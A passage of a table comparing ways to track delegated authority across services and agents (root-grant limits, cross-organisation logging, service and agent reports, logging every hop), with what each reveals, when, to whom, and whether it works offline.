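| Limits in the root grant | How far authority may travel and to whom, but no actual hops | Before any hop | Log readers | Yes |
| Logging between organisations | Hops that cross from one company to another | Before first use, possibly only seconds before | Log readers | Inside a company, yes; a hop to another company must reach the log before use |
| Reports from services | Every recorded hop behind a request | During or after the request | Log readers, or nobody if the service reports directly to Ana | Yes |
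| Reports from agents | Whatever each agent reports, possibly including unused hops | When the reports reach her, possibly before use | The agents that pass the reports up | Yes, with reports sent after reconnecting |
| Logging every hop | Every recorded hop behind a request, and unused hops that someone has logged | Before first use, possibly only seconds before | Log readers | Agents can sign offline, but each hop must reach the log before use |
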